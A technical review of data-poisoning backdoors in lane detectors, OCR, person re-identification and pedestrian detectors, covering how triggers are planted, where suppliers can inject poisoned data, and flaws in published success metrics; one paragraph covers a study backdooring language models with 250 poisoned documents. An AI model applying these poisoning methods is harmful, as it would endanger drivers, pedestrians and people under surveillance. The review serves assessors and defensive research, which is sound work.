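# Data-Poisoning Backdoors in Lane Detection, Text Recognition, Person Re-identification and Pedestrian Detection

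## How data poisoning plants a backdoor, and what the four systems do

A data-poisoning *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model learns from a small number of altered training examples. Engineers train a vision model on a large collection of images, each with an *annotation* that gives the correct answer. An attacker who can alter that collection, for instance through a data supplier, can teach the model to behave differently only when a chosen pattern or object, the *trigger*, is in view. The model works normally the rest of the time. Ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger.

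*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoors from two other kinds of poisoning: indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers a model's accuracy on everything, and targeted poisoning, which makes the model misread one image chosen in advance. A backdoor should work on any image to which the attacker can add the trigger.

Most research on data-poisoning backdoors concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Zhang, Liu and colleagues still described the field as mostly about classifiers in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024). Lane detectors, text-recognition software, person re-identification systems and pedestrian detectors all produce something more complicated than a label, but the mechanism is easiest to see in a classifier.

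### BadNets and the classifier case

Later researchers usually trace the subject to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues began with small grey images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images and added a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, to the bottom right-hand corner, which is always dark in the originals. They then changed the copies' labels and added them to the training set. In one version, they labelled every marked digit as the next digit up. The resulting network misread 0.48% of ordinary digits, slightly fewer than the 0.50% misread by a network trained on clean data, and gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked digits. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training data.

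Gu and colleagues then used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the poisoned samples trained the network to classify stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The network misclassified 90.3% of those stop signs this way, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph illustrates the danger but is little evidence of how often the attack would work on real signs.

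Unlike someone who only supplies data, the BadNets attacker also ran the training, and in some of the digit experiments he had to change its settings before the poisoned data planted a backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, treats control of training as a separate and stronger kind of attack. But poisoned data alone can be enough. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Adding about 50 poisoned samples to some 600,000 clean ones gave that attacker a success rate above 90% against face-recognition models.

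A worked example fixes the terms. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, birds among them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the BadNets attack on it, with unmodified training, and found about 75 poisoned samples sufficient. Suppose the attacker takes 75 pictures of cats, trucks and ships, adds a small patch to each and relabels them "bird". The *poisoning rate*, the share of poisoned samples among all training examples, is 75 / 50,000, or 0.15%. (The same 75 images equal 1.5% of the 5,000 in a single class, and Turner and colleagues use that denominator for some of their results, so it pays to check which one a study means.)

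The owner now trains the model and measures its *clean accuracy*, its accuracy on images without the patch. This reveals little about whether the model has a backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), a BadNets attack on the same collection left clean accuracy at 81.2%, against 81.4% for a model without a backdoor. Next, someone who knows the trigger adds it to 1,000 new test images, none of which shows a bird. If the model labels 950 of them as birds, the *attack success rate* is 95%. A clean model might label 20 of them as birds anyway, a *baseline score* of 2%. These counts are invented, but any real claim about an attack's success needs both rates. The calculation is this simple only because each answer is either "bird" or not.

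### Why the model learns the patch

Training adjusts a model to reduce its error, and a meaningless feature can do that as well as a meaningful one. Nothing in a picture of a truck explains the label "bird", but the 75 mislabeled pictures all contain the patch, so a shortcut from patch to "bird" removes their error and adds almost none elsewhere. Gu and colleagues found traces of such a shortcut inside their networks. In the digit model, some first-layer filters responded to the trigger, and in the traffic-sign model, groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present.

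A person can also easily spot a truck labelled "bird". This is *mis-annotated poisoning*, in which the annotation is visibly wrong for the image. In *clean-annotation poisoning*, the annotation looks correct to a person who inspects the image; papers on classifiers call this "clean-label" or "label-consistent" poisoning. Simply patching real birds and leaving their labels alone works badly, because the model can recognise the birds without relying on the patch. Turner and colleagues found that even with a quarter of a class patched, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes.

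The attack worked better when the pictures were altered slightly, so that a model had trouble recognising them but a person still saw a bird. With 75 of these images, it succeeded more than 50% of the time on half the classes. When the trigger was removed from the poisoned images, the model's error on them stayed high throughout training, so it had learned the trigger and very little about the pictures underneath. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a dataset is safe because its annotations look correct, although having to keep them that way makes the attacker's job harder.

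### Backdoors, evasion and real objects

Backdoors are easy to confuse with *evasion attacks*, also called adversarial examples, which are common in published work on fooling vision systems. An evasion attacker leaves training untouched and searches for a change to the input that makes the trained model fail, such as a sticker with a specially computed pattern on a stop sign. The pattern has to exploit weaknesses the model already has. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first and trains the model to fail when it appears, so the trigger can be as simple as a plain yellow square.

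The practical way to separate the backdoor's effect from the patch's obstruction of the image is to show the same trigger to a model trained on clean data. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* includes this comparison. With the trigger present, the clean model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 77.8%, and the BadNets model's fell from 81.2% to 10.1%, roughly the score for giving the same answer to every picture in a ten-class test. The clean model's loss of 3.6 points is due to the patch obstructing the image. Nearly all of the rest of the BadNets model's drop is due to the backdoor, though the comparison favors the attacker because the experimenters trained 50 models per attack and kept the one with the widest gap. A study that reports only its poisoned model's performance with the trigger present doesn't let the reader separate the two effects.

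It also matters how the trigger got into the picture. In a *digital test*, the experimenter edits it into stored images. In a *physical test*, a camera photographs a real object, whose appearance changes with distance, angle and light. BadNets used one Post-it as a physical trigger, and Chen and colleagues used a pair of reading glasses. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran the first broad study of physical triggers, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They collected 3,205 images of ten volunteers with seven everyday triggers (dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings).

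With a quarter of the training set poisoned, six of the seven objects reached at least 98% success on one common face-recognition network. The same network without a backdoor scored 10%, about what chance would give with ten people to choose from. Earrings reached only 69%. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to their position, because face-recognition models depend on the middle of the face and are less sensitive to its edges. Their summary that every trigger except the earrings exceeded 90% slightly overstates the results, since white tape reached only 81% on another of their three networks.

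The set-up limits how widely the result applies. The test photographs showed the same ten volunteers as the training photographs, and the attacker had to poison about 15 to 25% of the data, a far larger share than the 50 images in 600,000 that Chen and colleagues poisoned. The attacker's work is easier, however, because models poisoned with digitally inserted pictures of an object also responded when a person wore the real object.

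### What the four systems take in and put out

A lane detector takes an image from a car's front camera and returns the lane boundaries in it. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, represent the output as a list of boundaries, each a set of points along the line. Some detectors decide for every pixel whether it lies on a boundary, some choose the boundary's most likely position in each row of the image, some fit the coefficients of a polynomial curve, and others adjust preset line shapes.

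The harmful output here is a misplaced or missing lane boundary. Zhang and colleagues define four errors. If all lanes vanish, the lane system stops working. If a bend is detected as straight, the car may carry on where it should turn. Lines rotated about their starting points can steer the car into the next lane or oncoming traffic, and lines shifted sideways by a few pixels pull it off centre. The shift is probably the hardest to notice because the detected lanes still look plausible.

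Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into a character string, usually by finding the regions that contain text and then reading each one. Errors can replace, add or remove characters, and a replaced digit in a bank account number would do obvious damage. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) studied a backdoored model that reads every letter correctly but also inserts a Unicode character that has no width on screen. A person checking the text can't see the character, but it may cause errors in software that later processes the text. They cite an earlier demonstration in which such characters led Google Translate to render an English death threat as "Ti voglio bene", an Italian expression of affection.

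Person re-identification matches pictures of the same person across different cameras. The model converts a cropped image of a pedestrian into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that should be close to the vectors of other pictures of that person. To search for someone, software compares the vector of one image, the *query*, with the vectors of the stored images, the *gallery*. It then ranks the gallery by similarity and shows an operator the top results.

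In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2022) set out to cause two kinds of failure. The right person's pictures can drop out of the top results, letting someone evade a search, or another person's pictures can take their place, letting someone pass for somebody else. *DiffPhysBA* (2024) defines the two goals separately. Its non-targeted attack succeeds when none of the top results shows the right person. Its targeted attack succeeds when at least one of them shows the intended victim, even if the right person also appears.

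A pedestrian detector takes a street or surveillance image and returns a box for each person it finds, so the number of boxes varies and may be zero. Each box has coordinates, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the surrounding software ignores boxes with low scores. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes four backdoor effects for object detectors in general: a box appears where there is no object, an object near the trigger changes class, every object in the image changes class, or an object near the trigger loses its box. For a car, a lost box is the worst of these, because the car may not brake for a person in its path. A false pedestrian on a motorway is also dangerous, because the car may brake hard for no reason.

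### Where "relabel to class X" breaks down

The BadNets recipe comes closest to working unchanged in an object detector, because a detector assigns classes. The BadNets traffic-sign network was itself a detector, and relabelling was enough there because the attacker wanted only to change the type of sign. But an image may hold a dozen objects, and Chan and colleagues point out that the model has to learn which of them the trigger affects. To make a pedestrian vanish, the attacker has no class to relabel the person with. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), the experimenters instead drew a box round everyone except the person in the trigger T-shirt. The missing box serves as the false annotation, because the detector treats a person without a box as background during training, as *TransCAB* (2022) explains.

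In OCR, the annotation is a whole string. Reading one letter resembles classification, but the attacker has to choose which character to change and keep the rest correct, or the damage is immediately obvious. Unlike a class label, the string can also grow or shrink. Conti and colleagues rely on this when they add an invisible character, which makes the string one character longer while every visible letter is still read correctly.

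Lane annotations contain no class to swap, so the attacker has to draw a false line, decide how far it departs from the real one, and keep it plausible as a lane. The usual methods for poisoning images while leaving their annotations correct don't carry over either, because they push an image towards another class and, as Han and colleagues observe, a lane model has no classes. They instead exploited the resizing step before training, using images that look correctly annotated at full size but no longer match their annotations once the software shrinks them.

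Re-identification training data has a label for each person, and an attacker can change these labels. But a deployed system searches for people who were not in its training data. Market-1501, a standard test collection, likewise has 751 people for training and 750 different people for testing. A backdoor that ties a certain hat to one training identity can't make the wearer match someone added to the gallery later, so Sun and colleagues replaced the fixed trigger with one generated for each target from a reference picture of that person.

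## Where poisoned data can enter and what the attacker must know

Anyone assessing one of these systems should first list the outsiders who handled its data or the model itself before it went into use, and note whether each could change the images, the annotations, or the model's *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts). Cinà and colleagues sort the opportunities for poisoning by how the owner builds the model: training it from scratch on collected data, *fine-tuning* a downloaded model by training it briefly on a smaller dataset, or paying another company to do the training. An owner who outsources the training can test the model on data the contractor never saw, but such a test will usually miss a backdoor.

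### Public datasets

The simplest way to poison a model is to publish an altered dataset and wait for someone to train on it. Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who does this to object detectors. Sun and colleagues assume the same for person re-identification, and point out that many developers use other people's datasets because building one takes so much time and money. Re-identification probably depends on public data more than the other three tasks, because its training set needs pictures of the same people from several cameras, which few developers can collect themselves. Researchers use public datasets for lane and pedestrian detection too, but their papers contain little information about what commercial products train on, so an assessor has to ask the supplier.

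An attacker can poison some datasets even when everyone downloads the original rather than an altered copy. Some very large image-text collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a web domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues (2023) described this attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They found that many popular collections included domains that had expired months earlier and were available to buy, which would give an attacker control of a modest fraction of a whole dataset. They also looked for existing attacks of this kind and found none.

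The standard datasets for the four tasks are much smaller and circulate as complete sets of files, so buying domains would not alter them. The attack could still reach these systems indirectly if a developer starts from a general-purpose model trained on web images.

### Purchased data and outsourced annotation

Of the four tasks, lane detection most clearly depends on outside suppliers. Han and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars commonly pay other companies to annotate their images, and they assume the attacker is a malicious data vendor or annotation service. They also cite TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence. The programme shows that officials are concerned about the threat, but it is not evidence that any vendor has poisoned data. Pedestrian detectors for cars need the same kind of road images, so they have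 the same exposure. *Dangerous Cloaking* likewise assumes an outsourcing arrangement in which the attacker can manipulate the data.

A data vendor can do more than an annotation service, although Han and colleagues treat them together. The vendor supplies both the images and the annotations, while the service receives the owner's images and returns lane points or boxes. Han and colleagues' trigger is a particular arrangement of two traffic cones that they could not find in common traffic datasets, so a service that returned only lane points would have no triggered images to mislabel. It would also have to return altered images, which an owner who had kept the originals could notice. The T-shirt attack in *Dangerous Cloaking* suits an annotator better. If someone wearing the shirt already appears in the footage, the annotator only has to leave out that person's box.

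An attacker who can alter images but not annotations can also plant a backdoor. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) did this to object detectors in *Attacking by Aligning*, using clean-annotation poisoning. Annotating purchased images in-house therefore removes only part of their risk.

OCR training often needs no annotators. Conti and colleagues made their 5,000 training images with an open-source program that printed lines of Shakespeare in more than 100 fonts. The program takes the text as input, so it produces the annotation along with the image. A developer who works this way should check the generating software and any model that came from elsewhere, rather than annotators.

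### Pretrained models and outsourced training

Conti and colleagues consider a malicious model provider more realistic than before, because people now routinely download trained models from public repositories such as Hugging Face and ModelZoo. OCR is the most exposed of the four tasks, since many users install a trained text reader instead of training their own. Developers of pedestrian detectors usually fine-tune a pretrained general object detector. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor; Chan and colleagues report that theirs survived it. Re-identification and lane-detection models also commonly start from a pretrained network.

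A model provider can poison the data, but it can also change the training procedure, edit the weights or tamper with the code. Work on object detectors suggests that this extra access makes attacks more effective. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) retested earlier attacks that altered only the data and were meant to make detectors miss objects. On two common detectors, those attacks and modified versions of them hid between 29% and 62% of the objects carrying the trigger. When the training objective was also changed to penalise the model for recognising an object with the trigger, the figure rose to at least 97%.

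Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is unreliable against detectors, and that adding more poisoned samples doesn't fix it. The evidence supports calling it unreliable, but it can still work. On a third detector, one data-only attack hid 98% of the objects, and on a fourth, the original data-only method for changing an object's class did better than theirs. They were also arguing for a threat model in which the attacker controls training, which their own method requires. A weak result for data poisoning therefore gives an assessor little evidence that a downloaded model is safe.

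### What each attacker has to know

The main studies assume quite different attackers. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) assumes the most knowledgeable one. Its method, DBALD, uses an image generator to add a natural-looking trigger to road scenes. The table includes what the attacker must do once the system is running, because a backdoor is useless to someone who can't present the trigger.

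| Study | Attacker's position | Knowledge of the victim's model | Needed when the system runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, mis-annotated version | Data or annotation vendor | None | Two cones placed on the road |
| Han and colleagues, clean-annotation version | Data or annotation vendor | How the software shrinks images | Two cones placed on the road |
| Zhang and colleagues | Someone with the training set | Type of lane detector, for one stage | Mud-like marks on the road or lens |
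| Liao and colleagues | Someone with the training set | The model the victim will deploy | A physical trigger such as a cone or mud |
| Conti and colleagues | Partial access to training data, or the model provider | None as data supplier, full as provider | A document image with a small patch at a letter |
| Sun and colleagues | Dataset publisher | None, but may query the trained model | Digitally altered images |

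The mis-annotated attack by Han and colleagues requires the least of the attacker, who changes some images and their lane points without knowing the detection algorithm. It worked against four kinds of lane detector.

Han and colleagues' clean-annotation version is harder to carry out than they suggest. It exploits the resizing step before training, so the attacker must know which scaling function the victim's software uses. They found that 20 of 21 open-source lane detectors used one of four common functions, and they propose adding images prepared for each one to the dataset. But only the images that match the victim's software would help, so the attacker might have to plant several times as many. The method also depends on the size to which the software shrinks the images. Han and colleagues do not discuss this, and the four detectors they tested used four different sizes. A vendor who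 knows nothing about the customer's software would have to guess both the function and the size.

Zhang and colleagues state that their attacker has access only to the training set. But one stage of their method, BadLANE, uses part of a clean model of the same type as the target to make the trigger work in different light and weather. The attacker could train this stand-in on the same data, so this stage requires knowing the type of model but not having the victim's own copy. Leaving the stage out lowered the attack success rate by about 5 to 10 percentage points under changed light and weather, and barely lowered it under changed viewpoints. The attack can therefore work without knowledge of the model, so an assessor shouldn't dismiss it just because the data supplier lacks that knowledge.

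The attacker in Liao and colleagues' method must have the original training set and know in advance which model the victim will deploy. The attacker uses a network with the same architecture to find where in each image a trigger will have the most influence. A supplier to a carmaker with closed software would usually have no way to learn which model the carmaker will deploy. An attacker can learn more from open-source driving software. Han and colleagues, for example, could identify the general type of lane detector in both Baidu's Apollo and OpenPilot.

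Conti and colleagues consider two attackers against OCR, one with "partial access to the training data" and one who provides the finished model. They tested poisoning rates from 5% to 100% and report 90% success only when more than 60% of the samples were poisoned. Someone who controls that much of the data is close to being the sole supplier, so "partial access" understates what the attacker needs, and the experiment fits the model provider much better.

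The attack by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, requires little of the attacker during training but a lot afterwards. The trigger is an invisible change to the pixels, so someone has to edit the digital image, and wearing a particular piece of clothing will not activate it. Evading a search requires altering only the query, but passing for another person, as Sun and colleagues define it, requires the same trigger in both the query and the gallery image it should match. The attacker therefore needs write access to the operator's stored pictures, and an intruder with that access could delete or replace them instead.

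### How much poisoned data is enough, and has anyone done it?

Recent work on language models suggests that a larger training set may not protect against poisoning, even though one supplier's images become a smaller share of the total. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into the text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

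Nobody has shown that vision models behave the same way. Han and colleagues poisoned at most 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a standard lane-detection collection, which is 2.8%. In a collection of a million images, an attacker who needed the same share would have to poison about 28,000, while one who needed the same number would have to poison only 100. Han and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Conti and colleagues all varied the amount of poisoned data in a dataset of fixed size, so their results cannot show whether the share or the number matters. Until someone also varies the dataset size, it is safer to ask how many images a supplier contributed as well as what percentage.

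Cinà and colleagues mention two real cases of poisoning. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels to Google's image search under the label "Jewish baby strollers". Neither case involved a hidden trigger. For lane detection, OCR, person re-identification and pedestrian detection, there is no publicly documented case of a data-poisoning backdoor outside an experiment. That is only weak reassurance, because a backdoor is hard to notice until someone triggers it. The reasons to take the threat seriously are laboratory results and how easily outsiders can reach the data.

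### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to guard, where appropriate, against manipulation of the training data ("data poisoning") and of pretrained components ("model poisoning"). The Act counts remote biometric identification as high-risk, which probably includes person re-identification when an operator uses it to identify people at a distance. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for such systems, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it from August 2026. The amendment moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, but Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so a car's lane or pedestrian detector has no fixed date. Ordinary document OCR will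 usually fall outside the high-risk category. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a revised taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. It is voluntary but gives assessors standard terms for an attacker's powers, including control of the training data, the labels or the model, and the ability to query the model.

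## Measuring attack success when the output is not a class label

Lanes, text, rankings and boxes can be partly wrong, so researchers must decide how wrong an output has to be for an attack to count as a success, and their criteria differ considerably. A model with no working backdoor scores about 50% on two of the scales and probably about 93% on another. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and the baseline score.

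### Lanes: angles and points

Han and colleagues measure how far the attack would turn the car. They mark the car's position, P, and the point it should head for, G, which is the midpoint between the far ends of the two true lane boundaries. They then find the same midpoint for the predicted boundaries, T. The *rotation angle* is the angle between the line from P to G and the line from P to T:

α = arccos [ (PG · PT) / (length of PG × length of PT) ]

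Suppose G lies 400 pixels straight ahead of the car in the image, and a backdoored model puts T 400 pixels ahead and 200 pixels to the left. The angle between them, measured from the car, is about 27°. A perfect clean model would score 0°, and a real one scores slightly more because its lanes are never exactly right. With the two traffic cones in the picture, Han and colleagues found that four clean detectors averaged between 0.8° and 3.1°, while the backdoored versions averaged between 18.5° and 25.7°. The cones' effect on a clean model is far too small to explain that gap.

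The angle has no sign, so a swing to the left scores the same as an equal swing to the right. An average of 24° could come from an error of 24° in every image, or from 48° in half of them and none in the rest. If the model finds no lanes, T does not exist and the angle cannot be computed. Han and colleagues also claim a success rate of about 96% in their introduction, but the angles given in the body of the paper are better evidence, because the paper never sets the angle at which an attack succeeds.

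Zhang and colleagues instead adapt the usual accuracy score for the TuSimple collection, which both teams used. Accuracy is the number of lane points the model places within 20 pixels of the true annotation, divided by all the points in that annotation. For the attack success rate, they substitute the poisoned annotation, meaning the false lanes the attacker wants:

ASR = points within 20 pixels of the poisoned annotation / all points in the poisoned annotation

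If the false lanes contain 100 points and the model places 90 of them within 20 pixels, the score is 90%.

The two teams disagree about which measure is right. Han and colleagues object to counting points because equal scores can hide very different effects. If two models each miss half the true lane points, one by 25 pixels and the other by 300, they get the same score, even though the first might make the car drift a little and the second might send it into the next lane. Zhang and colleagues reply that a larger angle is not always what the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted a small, plausible sideways shift and the lanes swing by 40°, the attack has failed but still scores very well on angle.

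Both objections are valid. The angle is more useful for judging danger, and the point score for judging how precisely the attacker controls the output. Neither measures whether a car would leave its lane. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* proposes two metrics that come closer to measuring this. End-to-End Lateral Deviation is based on the requirements of autonomous driving, and Per-frame Simulated Lateral Deviation is a substitute that needs less computation. The main studies of lane-detection backdoors use neither of these metrics.

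### Why a failed lane attack can score 53% or 93%

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to shift every lane sideways by 60 pixels. A clean model's correct points lie 60 pixels from the attacker's points, which is three times the tolerance. By the formula, a clean model should therefore score close to zero, but none of the published scores is near zero.

The clearest case is PolyLaneNet, a detector that fits polynomial curves. A BadNets-style attack, which puts a white patch in the corner of the image, scored 52.6% with the trigger exactly as in training. The score stayed between 52.7% and 53.0% when the patch's position, shape, viewpoint or size changed, or when sunlight, shadow, rain or snow was added. A second older attack, which blends a fixed picture into the image, stayed between 53.0% and 53.2%. If a backdoor is working, at least some of these changes should affect its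 score. On the other three detectors, the lowest scores for the older attacks are also between about 51% and 53%.

The most likely explanation is that about 53% is the baseline score. This fits the result from Liao and colleagues, who reused the 20-pixel measure and got 52.98% for the BadNets patch on another detector, ADNet. It is still an inference, because neither team reports a clean model's score on the triggered images.

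The scoring code may explain how a clean model could match half of the attacker's points. A TuSimple annotation gives a lane's horizontal position at a fixed set of image rows and marks the rows that the lane does not reach. If the code counts a row as correct when both the prediction and the annotation mark it as empty, those rows stay correct when the attacker shifts the lane. For a lane that appears in only 24 of 50 annotated rows, a clean model would agree with the attacker on the 26 empty rows and none of the others, and score 52%.

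TuSimple's evaluation code might also allow a larger horizontal error on sloping lanes. If it measures the 20 pixels perpendicular to the lane instead of along the image row, the horizontal allowance reaches 60 pixels once a lane leans about 70° from vertical, and the attacker's whole shift falls within tolerance. An assessor should check the code for both rules, then score a clean model's output on the triggered images against the shifted annotations to see whether an unattacked model would also pass.

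If the baseline is 53%, the older attacks look much weaker, but BadLANE does not. On LaneATT, an anchor-based detector, the two-cone attack averaged 70.5% across all conditions. That is only about two-fifths of the way from the baseline to the practical ceiling, which is the model's clean accuracy of 95%. BadLANE's 92.8% on the same detector is nearly at the ceiling.

Lane straightening is a worse test because most lanes in TuSimple's motorway images are already nearly straight, so the false annotation largely coincides with the true one. On three of the four detectors, every method that Zhang and colleagues compared scored between 93.2% and 94.7%. On PolyLaneNet they all scored about 87%, including the corner patch that had apparently achieved nothing in the offset test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions on triggered and ordinary images may overlap. The baseline is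 therefore probably about 93%, or 87% on PolyLaneNet, and it's impossible to tell from these scores whether the attack works. Scoring only the bends in curved lanes would be more informative.

Rotation has a similar problem. The attacker turns each lane by 4.5° about its starting point, so the true and false lanes begin together and separate slowly. For a lane running straight up the image, the two stay within 20 pixels of each other for about the first 250 pixels, so a clean model's points there also count as matches for the false lane. On PolyLaneNet, BadLANE scored 67.4% and the corner patch 60.2%, so BadLANE may have been only a few percentage points above the baseline.

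Lane disappearance should have a low baseline, since a good detector rarely loses a lane when it isn't under attack. The point formula fails here for a different reason. A poisoned annotation with no lanes contains no points, so the denominator is zero. Liao and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the share of lanes that vanish. Zhang and colleagues don't explain what they counted, but their figures look sensible. The two attacks that scored 53% against PolyLaneNet in the offset test scored only 9% and 5% in the disappearance test.

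The baseline matters for real-world tests too. Liao and colleagues photographed cones on closed roads and report 57% success for the offset attack on 100 images, but they don't make clear whether they counted points or images. The backdoor worked fairly often if 57 of the images showed the shift, but the result could be almost entirely baseline if the figure means that 57% of the points matched. The baseline probably also varies with the images, since their lowest offset scores on CULane, which includes city streets, were about 47%.

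### Text: character errors and a combined score

The usual measure for OCR is the *character error rate*. The scorer finds the smallest number of single-character edits that separate the software's text from the correct text. The edits are substitutions (S), insertions (I) and deletions (D), and the scorer divides their total by the number of characters in the correct text (N):

CER = (S + I + D) / N

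Character error rate is a poor success measure for a backdoor that swaps digits. If a document reads "PAY 500", which is seven characters including the space, then "PAY 5000" has one inserted character, and "PAY 900" and "PAV 500" each have one substituted character. All three outputs have an error rate of 1/7, or 14.3%, although "PAV 500" leaves the amount unchanged. A better measure is the share of triggered characters that the software reads as the attacker's chosen character, compared with how often a clean model makes the same mistake with the trigger present.

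Conti and colleagues instead define N as the number of correct characters plus all three kinds of error. Inserted characters then enlarge the denominator, so "PAY 5000" scores 1/8, or 12.5%. The difference is small when errors are rare, but it can matter when comparing error rates across papers.

To score the invisible character and the visible text together, Conti and colleagues take T, the percentage of triggers that produce the invisible character, and E, the character error rate after they remove any invisible characters:

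ASR = (T + 100 − E) / 2

A model that responds to 80% of triggers and misreads 5% of the visible characters scores (80 + 95) / 2, or 87.5%. A model with no backdoor responds to no triggers, but it still scores (0 + 100) / 2, or 50%, if it reads the text perfectly. Conti and colleagues measured this baseline by training models on unpoisoned data and testing them on triggered images, and they report a score close to 50%.

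A reader can partly recover the trigger success rate from the combined score, because T = 2 × ASR − 100 + E. A combined score of 90% means that at least 80% of triggers worked, and the exact figure depends on how often the model misreads the visible text. The abstract claims that the models produced invisible characters for "around 90%" of poisoned instances. If that figure comes from the combined score, it is right only if the models also misread about 10% of the visible characters. With an error rate of 5%, the figure would be 85%.

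Conti and colleagues also write that poisoning 20% of the samples gave an attack success rate "reaching 40% of precision". This number probably doesn't use the same scale, because a combined score of 40% would be worse than having no backdoor. They may mean the share of triggers that worked.

The combined score also ignores false alarms. The triggers sit on or beside the letter "a", so a model that added an invisible character after every "a", with or without a trigger, would get a perfect score for trigger recognition. Its character error rate on ordinary text would rise by only six or seven percentage points, because about one character in fifteen in English is an "a". Testers should count invisible characters in untriggered text separately.

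### Rankings: escaping a match and impersonating someone

Researchers normally report two scores for person re-identification. *Rank-k accuracy* is the share of queries for which at least one picture of the right person appears in the first k results. *Average precision* also takes account of where the other correct pictures fall. For a query with R correct pictures in the gallery, the scorer notes the position r of each one in the ranking, numbers the pictures j = 1, 2, 3 and so on in that order, and computes:

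AP = (sum of j / r over all correct pictures) / R

If the three correct pictures come 1st, 4th and 10th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3, or 60%. If an attack pushes them down to 11th, 12th and 20th, the average precision falls to about 14%, and the query also goes from success to failure at rank 10. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the average over all queries.

Rank-k accuracy is a better measure than average precision of whether someone can evade a search. An attack that moves the right person from first place to eighth can cut average precision sharply, but an operator who looks at ten results will still see that person. The evasion rate is 100% minus the rank-k accuracy on triggered queries. Sun and colleagues write that they subtract the accuracy on clean queries, which must be a mistake. For one of their models, the formula as written would give a success rate of 1.9%.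 The model's rank-10 accuracy on triggered queries was 1.07%, so the actual evasion rate was 98.9%.

Testing clean models on the triggered queries gives a baseline for evasion. The clean version of that model reached 98.4% accuracy at rank 10, so its baseline evasion rate was 1.6%. On DukeMTMC-reID, another standard collection, one clean model's rank-10 accuracy fell from 93.8% on ordinary queries to 83.1% on triggered ones, so its baseline evasion rate was about 17%.

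Impersonation requires a separate score, and Sun and colleagues define success in two ways. In their description, the attack must achieve evasion, making the right person disappear from the results, and also make the target appear. Their scoring procedure checks only whether the target appears in the top ten, so a list with nine pictures of the right person and one of the target would count as a success, although an operator would probably make the correct match.

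The impersonation results include no clean-model score for comparison. If ten results were drawn at random from a gallery of 750 equally common people, the target would appear among them about 1.3% of the time. The real baseline could be higher, because the query and the target's gallery picture carry the same trigger, and even a clean model may score them as more similar for that reason.

Another of their experiments shows why guessing the baseline is risky. When they replaced the part of the trigger that encodes the target's identity with random noise, impersonation succeeded 1.3% of the time at a poisoning rate of 39%, but 29.6% of the time at 49%. Both figures come from models trained on poisoned data, so neither is the missing baseline.

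### Boxes: vanished and invented pedestrians

A detector's box rarely matches the annotation exactly, so scoring first requires a rule for what counts as a match. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's annotated box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 25 pixels to the right. The boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box is 50 pixels to the right, the IoU drops to 0.33. Chan and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, so the first box would count as a match and the second would not.

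*Precision* is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for boxes usually raises recall and reduces precision. A detector's average precision is the area under its curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this value over object classes in detection papers, but over queries in re-identification papers, where average precision is computed from each query's ranked results.

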